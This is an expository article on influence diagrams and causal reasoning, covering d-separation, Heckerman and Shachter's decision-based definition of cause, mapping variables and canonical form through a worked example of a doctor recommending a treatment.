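# Influence diagrams, causal graphs and counterfactual reasoning

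## What do the nodes and arrows of an influence diagram mean?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision. Its nodes stand for what a decision maker can choose, what she is uncertain about and what she values, and its arrows show which of these are relevant to which others. Each uncertain quantity has a table of probabilities, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much she values it. She can use the graph and these numbers to work out her best choice.

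The diagram comes from decision analysis, the discipline that applies probability and utility to practical choices. By their own account in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented it in the mid-1970s. It replaced decision trees, which were awkward because they need a separate branch for every combination of choices and chance outcomes. Their founding article, *Influence Diagrams*, cites a 1976 report that the two wrote with three colleagues at SRI International under a contract with DARPA, the American defence research agency. The article began as a 1981 technical report and first appeared in a journal, *Decision Analysis*, in 2005 (Horvitz, *From the Guest Editor…*, 2005). In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that the original work lacked a formal account of the independence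 claims in the graph, and that researchers in automated reasoning therefore turned to Bayesian networks, a related kind of graph without decisions.

*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defines cause and effect in terms of decisions. It also describes a special class of influence diagrams from which one can compute what would have happened under a choice that nobody made. An ordinary influence diagram is not enough for this, because its arrows mean less than the word "influence" suggests.

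### Arrows and independence

A directed acyclic graph consists of nodes joined by arrows, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from x to y, then x is a parent of y and y is a child of x. The descendants of x are all the nodes reachable from x by following arrows. Such a graph cannot directly represent feedback, such as that between prices and quantities in a market. The modeller has to spread the feedback out over time, with one node for each period's price and one for each period's quantity.

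Take first a graph that contains only chance nodes, that is, uncertain quantities. This is a Bayesian network, or belief network. Two variables x and y are conditionally independent given z if, for someone who already knows z, learning y makes no difference to the probability of x:

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z).

To build the network, the modeller puts the variables in some order and asks, for each one, which of the earlier variables she needs in order to state its probability. Those become its parents. She claims that the remaining earlier variables are irrelevant once she knows the parents, and this claim lets her write the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values, as a product of small tables:

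P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

An influence diagram's assumptions about independence lie in its missing arrows. An arrow only allows for dependence, and the probabilities may still make the two variables independent. Shachter illustrates this in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* with a contest in which two coin spins determine a prize. Arrows run from both spins to the prize, but if both coins are fair and the player wins when they match, seeing one coin doesn't change her chance of winning.

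D-separation is the rule for finding independences that follow from several missing arrows at once. It is based on the three ways to connect three nodes in a row, and Shachter's chapter gives an everyday example of each. In a chain, both arrows point the same way, as in yesterday's stock price → today's price → tomorrow's price. Once we know today's price, yesterday's is no further help in predicting tomorrow's. In a fork, the middle node is a parent of the other two, as in first spin ← bias of the coin → second spin. The first spin helps us predict the second only if we don't know the bias. In a collider, both arrows point to the middle node, as in cold → sneezing ← cat allergy. The cold and the allergy are independent until we learn that the person is sneezing. After that, ruling out the allergy makes a cold more probable.

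A trail is any path between two nodes, whichever way its arrows point. Given a set L of observed nodes, a trail is active if every collider on it is in L or has a descendant in L, and no other node on it is in L. A report of the sneezing is therefore enough to link cold and allergy. The set L d-separates two nodes when no trail between them is active. In *d-Separation*, a paper from the late 1980s, Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) state the theorem that justifies this rule. If L d-separates two sets of nodes, they are independent given L in every distribution that has the product form above. If it does not, they are dependent given L in at least one such distribution. Any further conclusion about independence requires the probabilities as well as the graph.

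A false claim of independence can be expensive. Shachter recalls that the standard model of contract bidding, which dates from 1956, implicitly assumed that a company which knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake in 1971, after oil companies had lost many millions of dollars on leases along the Gulf Coast. In the corrected graph, the value of the contract is a common parent of all the bids, so winning makes it more likely that the winner's own bid was in error.

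Independence does not determine which way an arrow should point. In another of Shachter's examples, a mission needs a full gas tank, and a gauge indicates whether the tank is full. One can draw the fork gauge ← tank → mission or the chain gauge → tank → mission. Both make the gauge and the mission independent given the tank, and with suitable tables both yield the same probabilities, because Bayes' theorem lets one reverse the arrow between gauge and tank. Only the fork correctly represents what happens when somebody tampers with the gauge, since moving the needle to "full" does not fill the tank. An arrow between two chance nodes may follow a causal connection, and people usually find it easier to build the graph that way, but the definition does not require it.

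### Decisions, information and utility

An influence diagram adds decision nodes and a utility node to such a network. By convention, squares represent decisions and ovals represent chance nodes. A double oval represents a deterministic node, whose parents entirely determine its value, as the two spins determine the prize. A decision node has no table of probabilities because the decision maker chooses its value.

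An arrow's meaning depends on the node it enters. An arrow into a chance node, called a relevance arc, means that the node's probabilities may depend on the node at the arrow's tail, which can be another chance node or a decision. An arrow into a decision, called an information arc, means that the decision maker will know the value at its tail when she chooses. Arrows into the utility node come from the things she cares about, and the utility is a fixed function of them.

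In Shachter's holiday example, weather has an arrow to the forecast, the forecast has an arrow to the choice of activity, and both weather and activity have arrows to satisfaction. The arrow from the forecast to the activity means that the traveller will have read the forecast before she chooses. It does not mean that the forecast causes her choice, or that she has to take any notice of it. She will not know the weather when she chooses, even though her choice is a descendant of it. Current AI research keeps this convention. In the diagrams of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), arrows into a decision represent the information an artificial agent has when it acts.

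Because the traveller can respond to what she reads, she is really choosing a policy, a rule that gives the decision for each possible set of observations. With two possible forecasts and two activities she has four policies, among them the two that ignore the forecast. To compare them she computes the expected utility of each, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability under that policy times its utility:

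EU(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × U(outcome).

Solving the diagram means finding the policy that maximizes this sum. When decisions are made in sequence, the standard "no forgetting" assumption is that at each decision she still knows her earlier choices and everything she had observed before them. The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations, and finding the best one is still an active area of computational research. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) is a recent attempt at it.

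### A doctor's recommendation

Heckerman and Shachter work with a medical example, which they adapted from the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin. A doctor recommends for or against a treatment (r). The patient then takes it or does not (t), and is cured or not (c). The decision is r, while t and c are chance nodes, because the doctor can advise the patient but cannot choose for him. In the version that serves as the running example here, the graph is a plain chain, r → t → c, with invented numbers:

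- P(t = yes) is 0.8 if the doctor recommends the treatment and 0.2 if she advises against it.
- P(c = yes) is 0.7 if the patient takes the treatment and 0.4 if he does not.

Heckerman and Shachter draw one more arrow, from r to c, because some hidden factor, such as a gene, might affect both how a patient reacts to advice and how he reacts to the drug. Patients who take the drug against advice would then differ from those who take it on advice, and the recommendation would still help predict the cure even for someone who knew whether the patient took the treatment. Leaving the arrow out means assuming that this does not happen, so the chance of a cure is 0.7 for everyone who takes the treatment, whatever the doctor said.

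Multiplying along the chain gives the probability of each combination under each choice.

| Taken? | Cured? | Doctor recommends | Doctor advises against |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

The cure rate is the total probability of the rows in which the patient recovers. It is 0.56 + 0.08 = 0.64 if the doctor recommends the treatment and 0.14 + 0.32 = 0.46 if she advises against it.

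If she gives a cure the utility 1 and anything else 0, these rates are also the expected utilities, and she should recommend the treatment. But suppose its side effects reduce the utility by k, whether or not it works. The expected utility is then 0.64 − 0.8k if she recommends the treatment and 0.46 − 0.2k if she advises against it. Recommending is better only if k is below 0.3, which is the difference between the chances of a cure with and without the treatment, 0.7 and 0.4.

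### Observing, acting and asking what would have happened

We can ask three kinds of question about this example. The first is about what we can learn from an observation, without anyone changing anything about the patient. Suppose the doctor has recommended the treatment and later hears that the patient has recovered, but not whether he took it. The conditional probability that he took it is 0.56 / 0.64 = 0.875, up from 0.8 before the news.

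A question about action is about what a choice would bring about, such as whether recommending the treatment would make a cure more likely. The diagram can also answer this question, because r is a decision node and the tables show what to expect under each setting of it. Recommending the treatment raises the probability of a cure from 0.46 to 0.64.

An answer about observation is easy to mistake for one about action. Heckerman and Shachter open their paper with the standard warning, the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10 in 100 smokers and 1 in 100 non-smokers get the disease. An insurer can use these numbers to predict who will fall ill, but a smoker can't use them to work out whether quitting would lower her risk. If smoking causes the cancer, quitting may bring her risk down towards 1 in 100. But the same records would arise if a gene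 made all its carriers smoke, nobody else smoked, and the gene alone raised the risk of cancer. Quitting would then leave her risk at 10 in 100. More records of the same sort would not help her, because the correlation would be the same under both explanations. Smoking is now known to cause lung cancer, but the correlation alone could not have established that.

The doctor avoids this trap only because the recommendation is her own choice and her tables describe what follows from it. If she considered giving the drug to the patient without asking him, she would have to scrutinize the gap between 0.7 and 0.4 as closely as the figures on smoking. She would have to believe that the treatment is a cause of the cure, not just that patients who take it tend to recover.

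The remaining kind of question, a counterfactual, asks what would have happened under another choice, given what one observed under the actual one. The doctor recommended the treatment, the patient took it, and he recovered. Would he have recovered if she had advised against it? The figure of 0.46 doesn't answer this, because it is the cure rate for a patient about whom she knows nothing yet, and she has since seen this one take the treatment and recover. He may be someone who gets well with or without the drug, or he may have recovered because of it.

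Heckerman and Shachter conclude that the ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions but not for questions such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. In the running example, 70 in 100 patients who take the drug recover, compared with 40 in 100 of those who don't. Everyone who would recover without the drug may also recover with it. Or the drug may help more than 30 in 100 patients and harm some who would otherwise have recovered. Both possibilities fit the tables exactly, so they lead to the same recommendation, but the patient's chance of having recovered anyway is higher if the drug harms nobody.

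## When does one variable cause another in a decision problem?

The doctor's tables give the share of patients who recover after each recommendation, but not what a particular patient would have done after the other recommendation. Heckerman and Shachter describe this missing information in terms taken from Leonard Savage, the statistician who set out the standard theory of decision under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and then use it to define cause.

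### Acts, states and consequences

In Savage's scheme, an act is something the decision maker can choose, and a consequence is anything that may happen to her. A state of the world is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, and she has no control over it. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is bad. If he throws it away, he gets a five-egg omelet but may have wasted a good egg. The cook's choice is the act, the condition of the egg is the state, and the omelet is the consequence. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so anyone unsure about the consequence must be unsure about the state.

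The cook can find out the condition of the egg, but in most problems nobody can observe the state. Suppose a smoker has to decide whether to continue or quit, and the only consequence that matters is lung cancer. Each state determines whether the smoker would get cancer under each choice, so there are four possible states.

| State | If she continues | If she quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | she falls ill | she stays healthy |
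| 2 | she stays healthy | she stays healthy |
| 3 | she falls ill | she falls ill |
| 4 | she stays healthy | she falls ill |

If she quits and stays healthy, she is in state 1 or state 2, but she will never learn which, because she cannot also have continued smoking. In general, a problem with a acts and c consequences has at most cᵃ states worth distinguishing, here 2² = 4. One could describe the states more finely, for instance by how susceptible her lung tissue is to tar, but this decision doesn't require it. Heckerman and Shachter trace the idea of an unobservable state to Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 worked out how to compare the yields of different crops on the same plot when only one had grown there.

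### Responsive and unresponsive variables

Write X[S, D] for the value that X takes in state S after choice D. X is unresponsive to the decisions if the decision maker believes that, for every possible state S and any two choices D₁ and D₂,

X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

X is responsive to a decision if the choice affects X in at least one possible state, however improbable. Lung cancer is responsive to the smoker's decision unless she rules out both state 1 and state 4. Her genotype is unresponsive because quitting will not alter it.

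Nobody can observe a responsive variable before the decision, since its value may depend on the choice. Variables therefore need careful definitions. A patient's blood pressure today is unresponsive to a drug he may start tomorrow, and his blood pressure next month is a different variable.

Often a decision affects X only by way of something else, Y. X is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by Y if, for every possible state S and any two choices D₁ and D₂,

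Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

In other words, any two choices that give Y the same value also give X the same value. Y can be a single variable or a set of variables, and it may include decisions.

To apply either definition, the decision maker has to answer a counterfactual question. Would X be the same whatever she chose? Would it be the same if her choice made no difference to Y? Heckerman and Shachter's work rests on the fundamental assumption that people can easily answer such questions, which they support with their own experience of decision makers. Their account of causation therefore still relies on counterfactuals, but it replaces a disputed question about causes with a narrow what-if question that they expect people to find easier.

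### The definition of cause

A variable x is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by a set of variables C if the decisions cannot change x while C stays the same. C is a set of causes for x with respect to the decisions if it has this property and no smaller part of it does. If the decisions cannot change x at all, its set of causes is empty. Decisions have no causes in this framework, because the decision maker controls them.

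In the doctor's case, each of the two recommendations can lead to any of four combinations of "taken" and "cured", so there are 4² = 16 states, which describe four types of patient.

| Type of patient | Takes it if she recommends it | Takes it if she advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| complier | yes | no |
| defier | no | yes |
| always taker | yes | yes |
| never taker | no | no |

A complier or a defier may recover only with the drug, because it helps him, or only without it, because it hurts him. If the drug makes no difference, he recovers either way or not at all. These four possibilities for each of the two types make eight states. Always takers and never takers do the same thing whatever the doctor advises, and Heckerman and Shachter assume that the advice doesn't change their health either. This adds four states and excludes four others as impossible, such as that of a patient who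 would take the drug in any case but recover only if the doctor had recommended it.

In all twelve remaining states, if the two recommendations lead to the same t, they also lead to the same c. The cure is therefore unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by t. The empty set does not have this property, because if the drug helps a complier, that person recovers only if the doctor recommends it. So {t} is minimal, and taking the treatment is a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation.

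The recommendation is trivially a cause of the cure too, because if a choice stays the same, so does everything that follows from it. A variable can therefore have several sets of causes. Both {t} and {r} qualify here, but {r, t} does not, because either member is enough on its own. Whether {t} qualifies also depends on the four excluded states. If a patient might recover just because the doctor's confidence encouraged him, with or without the drug, only {r} would qualify.

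### Independence and unresponsiveness

If a variable is unresponsive to the decisions, it is also independent of them, because the state alone determines its value and the choice carries no information about the state. Any variable whose probability depends on a decision must therefore be responsive to that decision. In the running example, the recommendation raises the cure rate from 0.46 to 0.64, so the cure must be responsive to the recommendation.

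The converse fails, as Heckerman and Shachter show with a bet on a fair coin flipped by someone who does not know the bet. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one bet wins and the other loses, so winning is responsive to the bet. But either bet has a 1/2 chance of winning, so winning is independent of the bet. This independence requires an exactly fair coin. If the chance of heads were 51%, a bet on heads would be more likely to win than a bet on tails. Shachter and Heckerman note in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010) that other researchers often assume the converse holds.

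Limited unresponsiveness and conditional independence are even less related. Suppose half of all patients carry a certain gene. Carriers follow the doctor's advice, and the drug cures them. The others do the opposite of what she advises and never recover. If she recommends the drug, only carriers take it, and they recover; if she advises against it, only non-carriers take it, and they stay ill. Among patients who take the drug, the recommendation therefore predicts the cure perfectly, even though it affects each patient's health only by changing whether he takes the drug. In d-separation terms, t is a collider on the trail r → t ← gene → c, and observing t makes the trail active.

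In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 conference paper later put online, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) stated that limited unresponsiveness implies conditional independence. In their 1995 article, they used the doctor's example to show that it does not.

The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram reflect independence relations, so they can suggest a direct cause where there is none or omit a real one. A modeller who leaves out the gene has to draw an arrow from r to c as well as one from t to c, even though the recommendation acts only through the treatment. She needs no arrow from the bet to winning if she leaves out the coin, even though the bet is a cause of winning.

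### Direct and atomic interventions

A set of decisions is a direct intervention on a set of variables X if every variable in X is responsive to the decisions and every other chance variable is unresponsive to them in states limited by X. The decisions then affect the other chance variables only through X. The recommendation and a small payment to the patient for taking the drug are each direct interventions on t. A large payment may not be, because the patient could spend it on better health care and recover because of that care.

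An atomic intervention on x is a direct intervention on x alone. Its options are "idle", which does nothing to x, and one option for each value of x that forces x to take that value. The recommendation is not atomic, because some patients ignore it. Giving the drug without the patient's knowledge comes closer, but whether this is even a direct intervention depends on how the drug works. If the drug has only a placebo effect, a patient who would otherwise have taken it knowingly gets the drug either way, but he recovers only if he knows about it.

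Pearl's causal framework starts from the atomic intervention without defining it. Heckerman and Shachter object that recognizing an atomic intervention requires causal knowledge. Suppose we want to model how wealth affects happiness, and we can give someone a large sum of money that she knows is stolen. If she does not care how she gets rich, the gift is an atomic intervention on her wealth. Most people do care, so the gift would also affect their happiness directly, not only through their wealth. To classify the gift, we must already know whether it is a direct cause of happiness. A definition in terms of unresponsiveness makes this test explicit, although it still relies on the decision maker's counterfactual judgement.

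Shachter and Heckerman use these ideas to define when a whole influence diagram is causal. First, if no directed path leads from a decision to a variable, that variable must be unresponsive to the decisions. Second, if every directed path from the decisions to a variable passes through some set Y, the variable must be unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by Y. The coin diagram without an arrow fails because winning is responsive to the decision but no path leads to it. The doctor's diagram with the extra arrow passes because the arrow from r to c bypasses t, so the second requirement does not apply to t. A causal diagram must therefore show a path from a decision to every variable that responds to the decisions, but it may also contain arrows that do not represent causation.

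To meet this condition, the modeller can work through the diagram one node at a time. Heckerman and Shachter argued in 1994 that it is enough for each variable to be unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by its parents. The condition is also weak because it constrains only the part of the diagram downstream of the decisions. For example, if no decision affects the gas tank or its gauge, the arrow between them may point either way. In current AI research, a "causal influence diagram" must usually meet the stronger requirement that all arrows among the non-decision variables represent causal influence.

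### Causes relative to decisions

The definition departs from ordinary usage because it always relates causes to a list of decisions. Heckerman and Shachter defend this using the example claim that a person's gender causes breast cancer. In their example, a surgeon could change an embryo's chromosomes at conception or perform a sex-change operation at birth. Someone may well believe that changing the chromosomes would alter the risk of breast cancer, by way of gender, but that the operation would not. For that person, gender is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the chromosome decision but not with respect to the operation. The claim that gender causes breast cancer then makes no sense without naming the decision, and Heckerman and Shachter consider it an advantage that their definition requires people to be specific about this.

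A cylinder of gas with a movable top gives a similar result without any uncertainty about biology. Putting weights on the top sets the pressure, which determines the volume, so Heckerman and Shachter conclude that pressure causes volume with respect to the weights. Fixing the height of the top sets the volume, which determines the pressure, so they conclude that volume causes pressure with respect to the height. The laws of physics do not allow both interventions at once, so two variables in the same problem cannot always both have atomic interventions.

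The definition also implies that every chance variable in a set of causes must itself be responsive to the decisions. If the doctor's only decision is her recommendation, a gene cannot be a cause of the cure, however much it affects the way the drug works. No choice of hers changes the gene, so requiring the gene to stay the same excludes nothing, and minimality removes it from the set. Heckerman and Shachter admit that this may seem unappealing, but reply that the decisions need not be practicable, or even possible. For example, we can imagine a retroviral therapy that alters the patient's genes. With respect to the recommendation and this therapy together, the recommendation and the gene are causes of whether the patient takes the drug.

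How well the reply works depends on the therapy we imagine. Shachter and Heckerman later pointed out that if the therapy has a side effect on the patient's recovery, then the therapy and the drug together are a set of causes for the cure, but the gene and the drug are not. To count the gene as a cause of the cure, we have to imagine a therapy whose only direct effect is on the gene. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter defended the restriction on practical grounds. They asked what we use the notion of causality for, rather than what causality is, and argued that recognizing causes has no benefit where we cannot intervene. That is reasonable advice for a decision analyst, but it is less useful to a biologist who wants to know what a gene does before anyone can alter it.

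The restriction also saves work. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), the conference version of the 1995 article, points out that other methods require a causal explanation for every dependency. With those methods, a modeller who finds two variables correlated must decide whether one causes the other or something else links them. The decision-based definition lets her leave this open wherever the answer makes no difference to her choice.

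### Variables that cause each other

The definition allows mutual causes in some deterministic cases. In the coin bet, let m record whether the coin matches the bet and w whether the player wins. She wins exactly when they match, so m and w are causes of each other with respect to the bet. Any uncertainty breaks this symmetry. Suppose the person who flips the coin may cheat, making the player lose whichever way she bets. In the state where that person cheats, w is the same for both bets but m is different, so w is no longer a cause of m, although m is still a cause of w.

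This result reflects a weakness in the definition. Changing the bet always changes whether the coin matches it, so no two different bets leave m the same. Every variable therefore counts as unresponsive to the bet in states limited by m, because there are no cases to check. If the player writes her bet on a slip of paper before the flip, the definition makes the match a cause of what she wrote. Adding a decision that could force a match without changing the slip would remove this result, because two bets could then leave m the same and the slip different. The definition therefore gives sensible answers only if the available decisions can vary the supposed cause and effect separately.

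### Can a policy change just one thing?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that such clean changes tell us much about real policies. She argued in 2007 that in many realistic cases, the policy used to bring about a change also alters many other variables, some foreseen and some not. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, Cartwright and Efstathiou write that some accounts of causation follow one favoured method of finding causes too closely, while others follow the uses of causal knowledge, above all predicting the results of our efforts to change the world. They object that an account based on use gives no reason to trust our best methods of finding causes. The decision-based definition is an account of this sort.

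The objection about policies weakens Heckerman and Shachter's definition less than it weakens the idea of an atomic intervention, because the definition also applies to policies with side effects. One of Shachter and Heckerman's examples is a system upgrade meant to improve quality by fixing bugs, but which introduces new ones. Under the definition, the fixed bugs alone are then not a cause of the system's quality with respect to the upgrade. This answer is correct but may not be very useful. The more side effects a policy has, the more often the policy itself has to appear among the causes, and the less anyone learns about what a different policy would do. Modellers also need atomic interventions if they want to use a mapping variable, which represents the unknown way in which one chance variable depends on another.

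The complaint about methods is harder to answer because the definition rests on the decision maker's beliefs about states that nobody can observe. In the 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter accept that one person may believe that smoking causes cancer and another that a gene accounts for the correlation. They call both correct as long as their decisions are consistent with their beliefs. The definition makes clear what the two people disagree about but provides no method for settling the disagreement.

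### Deriving the graph from preferences

Heckerman and Shachter ask the decision maker directly what she believes about each state, while the economist Pablo Schenone infers her causal beliefs from her choices. In the model in his paper *Causality* (2018), she first picks a policy that forces some variables to take chosen values and leaves the others to nature. She then bets on those others, and her bets reveal her beliefs under that policy. In his example, the variables are a man's ability, education and lifetime earnings. If she sees that he has a college degree, she may bet on high earnings partly because the degree is evidence of ability, which it wouldn't be if she had forced him to get it.

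Schenone defines one variable as a cause of another if, with all other variables held fixed, forcing the first to take different values can change the decision maker's beliefs about the second. This definition covers only direct causes, so if ability raises earnings only through education, ability is not a cause of earnings.

He then lays down three axioms:

- No variables cause each other in a circle.
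- The causes of a variable stay informative about it, even if she has already observed or fixed some of them.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once she knows the causes of both.

Schenone also assumes that the decision maker maximizes expected utility and that the list of variables leaves out no common cause. He proves that her preferences then satisfy the axioms exactly when a directed acyclic graph represents them, with arrows from cause to effect, and that there is only one such graph. He therefore derives the causal graph instead of assuming it. A fourth axiom states that her beliefs about a variable are the same whether she observes the values of all its causes or forces them to take those values. If this axiom also holds, she can use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out the effects of her policies. Forcing a level of wealth through a gift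 of stolen money would violate the axiom, because she would not expect the same happiness as when she merely observed that level of wealth.

Since a policy can force any variable, a gene can be a cause, and causal claims no longer depend on which decisions are available. But Schenone's approach requires a complete set of idealized interventions, which Cartwright finds unrealistic. He also rules out mutual causes. In his view, variables such as speed, distance and time define one another and do not belong in the same causal model. If a model of the coin bet includes only the bet and the win, the bet is not a cause under his definition, because the odds are even for either bet. It is a cause under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, which concerns what happens in each state and not just how probable it is. Schenone would add the coin to the model, because his assumption about common causes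 requires a complete list, but he also requires every combination of values to have a nonzero probability, so the bet and the coin could not determine the win with certainty.

*Subjective Causality* (2024) starts from a decision maker's preferences among interventions, including conditional ones. She values the interventions' outcomes directly instead of betting on them. If her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she maximized expected utility in some causal model. A modeller can therefore test whether her choices are consistent with any causal model, though a smoker with a mistaken model of cancer could still pass.

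## What does canonical form add to an influence diagram?

In the doctor's tables, 70 in 100 patients who take the drug recover. This figure includes both the patients whom the drug cures and those who would have recovered without it. Canonical form separates the two groups by moving the uncertainty out of the recovery node and into a new variable. This variable describes how the patient's recovery depends on the drug, and the doctor's choice cannot alter it.

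### Variables whose values are functions

Heckerman and Shachter introduced this step in 1994 with the example of a smoker's decision whether to smoke. In the ordinary diagram, an arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer, and the cancer node has one probability for smokers and another for non-smokers. They add a node whose values are four possible states of the world, such as the one in which the smoker gets cancer only if she smokes. The cancer node is now a deterministic function of her decision and the new node, which contains all the uncertainty.

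The new node is a mapping variable, written x(Y), whose value is a function from Y to x. Balke and Pearl, who worked on the same idea at the same time, called it a response function. In the doctor's problem, t(r) is the function from her recommendation to what the patient does, and its four values are the types from the previous section: complier, defier, always taker and never taker. The function from treatment to cure, c(t), also has four values.

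| Value of c(t) | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| helped | recovers | stays ill |
| always cured | recovers | recovers |
| never cured | stays ill | stays ill |
| hurt | stays ill | recovers |

In Savage's scheme, as Heckerman and Shachter point out, a state of the world determines every chance variable for every possible choice, so the state is already one very large mapping variable. The variables t(r) and c(t) break this variable into parts that a person can think about separately. For example, a complier whom the drug helps is a patient in the state where he takes the drug only if advised to and recovers only if he takes it.

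We can occasionally observe a mapping variable in full. In *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (1995), Heckerman gives the example of how whether a car moves depends on whether it is started. We can watch the car before and after we start it, and if a parking attendant has locked a wheel, it stays still both times. We can't do this with the smoker, because she would have to both continue smoking and quit. We could still learn something about which function applies to her by testing how susceptible her lung tissue is to smoke.

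### The trouble with always takers

The doctor can choose either recommendation, so each state of the world determines what the patient does after each one. But she cannot choose whether he takes the drug. An always taker will take it whatever she advises. If he recovers, the drug may have helped him or he may have recovered anyway, and the consequences of each recommendation are the same in both cases. Savage's scheme requires the state and the act together to determine the value of every variable, but here they leave c(t) undetermined.

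Never takers raise the same problem, because we can't observe how they would do with the drug, whatever the doctor recommends. The doctor's problem therefore has only twelve possible states, although four values of t(r) and four of c(t) make sixteen pairs.

Heckerman and Shachter solve the problem by adding an atomic intervention on t, a decision that can leave the patient alone, make him take the drug or keep him from taking it. Every patient then has one definite outcome with the drug and one without it, and the sixteen pairs become sixteen different states. Their general definition allows a mapping variable x(Y) only if the decisions include an atomic intervention on every chance variable in Y.

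The intervention can be imaginary, but it must have no side effects. Heckerman and Shachter note that forcing a patient to take the drug may not qualify, because the force itself could make him worse. In Heckerman's car example, someone can make the battery fail by pouring its fluid on the ground. Blowing up the car would also work, but it would empty the fuel tank too. A modeller who calls a patient "helped" is therefore relying on an assumption about how he might have fared without the drug if everything else had stayed the same.

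### Why the decisions cannot change the function

Mapping variables are useful because a theorem connects them to the definition of cause. A variable x is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by Y exactly when x(Y) is unresponsive to the decisions. Roughly, the decisions affect x only through Y if and only if they cannot change how x depends on Y. The theorem assumes that the decisions include the atomic interventions that x(Y) requires.

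To prove one direction, suppose that x(Y) is unresponsive. Then in any given state, the same function from Y to x applies whatever the decision maker chooses. If two choices give Y the same value, they also give x the same value, so x is unresponsive in states limited by Y.

For the other direction, suppose that x(Y) is responsive. Then in some state, two choices lead to different functions, which give different values of x for at least one value of Y. If we combine each choice with atomic interventions that set Y to that value, Y is the same in both cases but x differs, so x is responsive in states limited by Y. Therefore, if x is unresponsive in states limited by Y, x(Y) is also unresponsive.

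For the patient who recovers only because the doctor's confidence encourages him, c(t) is "always cured" if she recommends the drug and "never cured" if she advises against it. By the theorem, her recommendation therefore affects his recovery in some way other than through the treatment.

The theorem also gives a second definition of cause. C is a set of causes for x if it is a minimal set for which x(C) is unresponsive to the decisions. In their conference paper, Heckerman and Shachter call such an x(C) a causal mechanism and illustrate it with an inverter, a circuit component that turns a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. The function from input to output describes the inverter's condition, and changing the input neither breaks nor repairs the inverter.

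### Building the diagram

An influence diagram is in canonical form if it meets two conditions:

1. Every chance node that is responsive to the decisions is a descendant of at least one decision node.
2. Every chance node that is a descendant of a decision node is deterministic.

Any chance node that does not descend from a decision must then be unresponsive, and all the uncertainty lies in these nodes. Shachter and Heckerman's 2010 restatement makes the first condition slightly stricter by requiring a variable that responds to two decisions to be a descendant of both, whereas the 1995 wording requires a path from only one.

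Heckerman and Shachter give a procedure for constructing such a diagram:

1. Draw a node for every decision and every chance variable.
2. Put the chance variables in order, starting with the unresponsive ones.
3. For each responsive variable x, find a set of causes C among the decisions and the variables earlier in the order. Add the mapping variable x(C), and make x a deterministic node whose parents are C and x(C).
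4. Decide which of the unresponsive variables, including the new mapping variables, depend on one another, and draw arrows between them accordingly.

The third step is always possible, because a decision maker who makes all the same choices in the same state gets the same consequences. If she has no other set of causes, she can use the decisions themselves.

We can apply this first to the problem without a gene, where the recommendation r is the only decision. Both t and c are responsive, and t comes first. Its cause is r, so we add t(r) and make t a function of r and t(r). For c, Heckerman and Shachter use r again instead of the more natural {t}, because c(t) is not available without an atomic intervention on t. They add c(r), which records whether the patient recovers after each recommendation, and the arrow from t to c disappears.

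In the fourth step, t(r) and c(r) turn out to depend on each other. The advice makes no difference to an always taker's health, so he would recover under either recommendation or under neither, while a complier might recover under only one. The resulting diagram is in canonical form, but it does not show that the advice works through the drug.

Adding the atomic intervention on t solves this problem. If the intervention is idle, the patient does what t(r) specifies, and otherwise he does what the intervention forces him to do. Now c can have t and c(t) as its parents, and the diagram contains the original chain r → t → c, with t(r) also pointing to t. The running example uses this version from here on, usually with the intervention idle.

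We can now add a gene, g, that affects how the patient reacts to both the advice and the drug. Neither decision changes it, so it comes first in the order and needs no mapping variable. The third step is the same as before for t and c. In the fourth step, Heckerman and Shachter draw arrows from g to t(r) and from g to c(t), assuming the two are independent once we know the gene. In canonical form, the gene therefore points to what type of patient he is, rather than to what he does and whether he recovers, as in the ordinary diagram.

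In the previous section, a modeller who left a gene out of an ordinary diagram had to draw a misleading arrow from the recommendation to the cure. In canonical form, she instead draws an arrow between t(r) and c(t), because the compliers in that example are the patients whom the drug helps. The diagram still shows that the recommendation affects the cure only through the treatment.

Canonical form also restores the missing arrow from the bet to winning in the coin example. Winning is responsive to the bet, so it must be a descendant of the bet. The mapping variable for winning has two possible values, "wins by betting heads" and "wins by betting tails", each with probability 1/2. This variable represents the coin toss that the modeller left out.

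### Numbers for the running example

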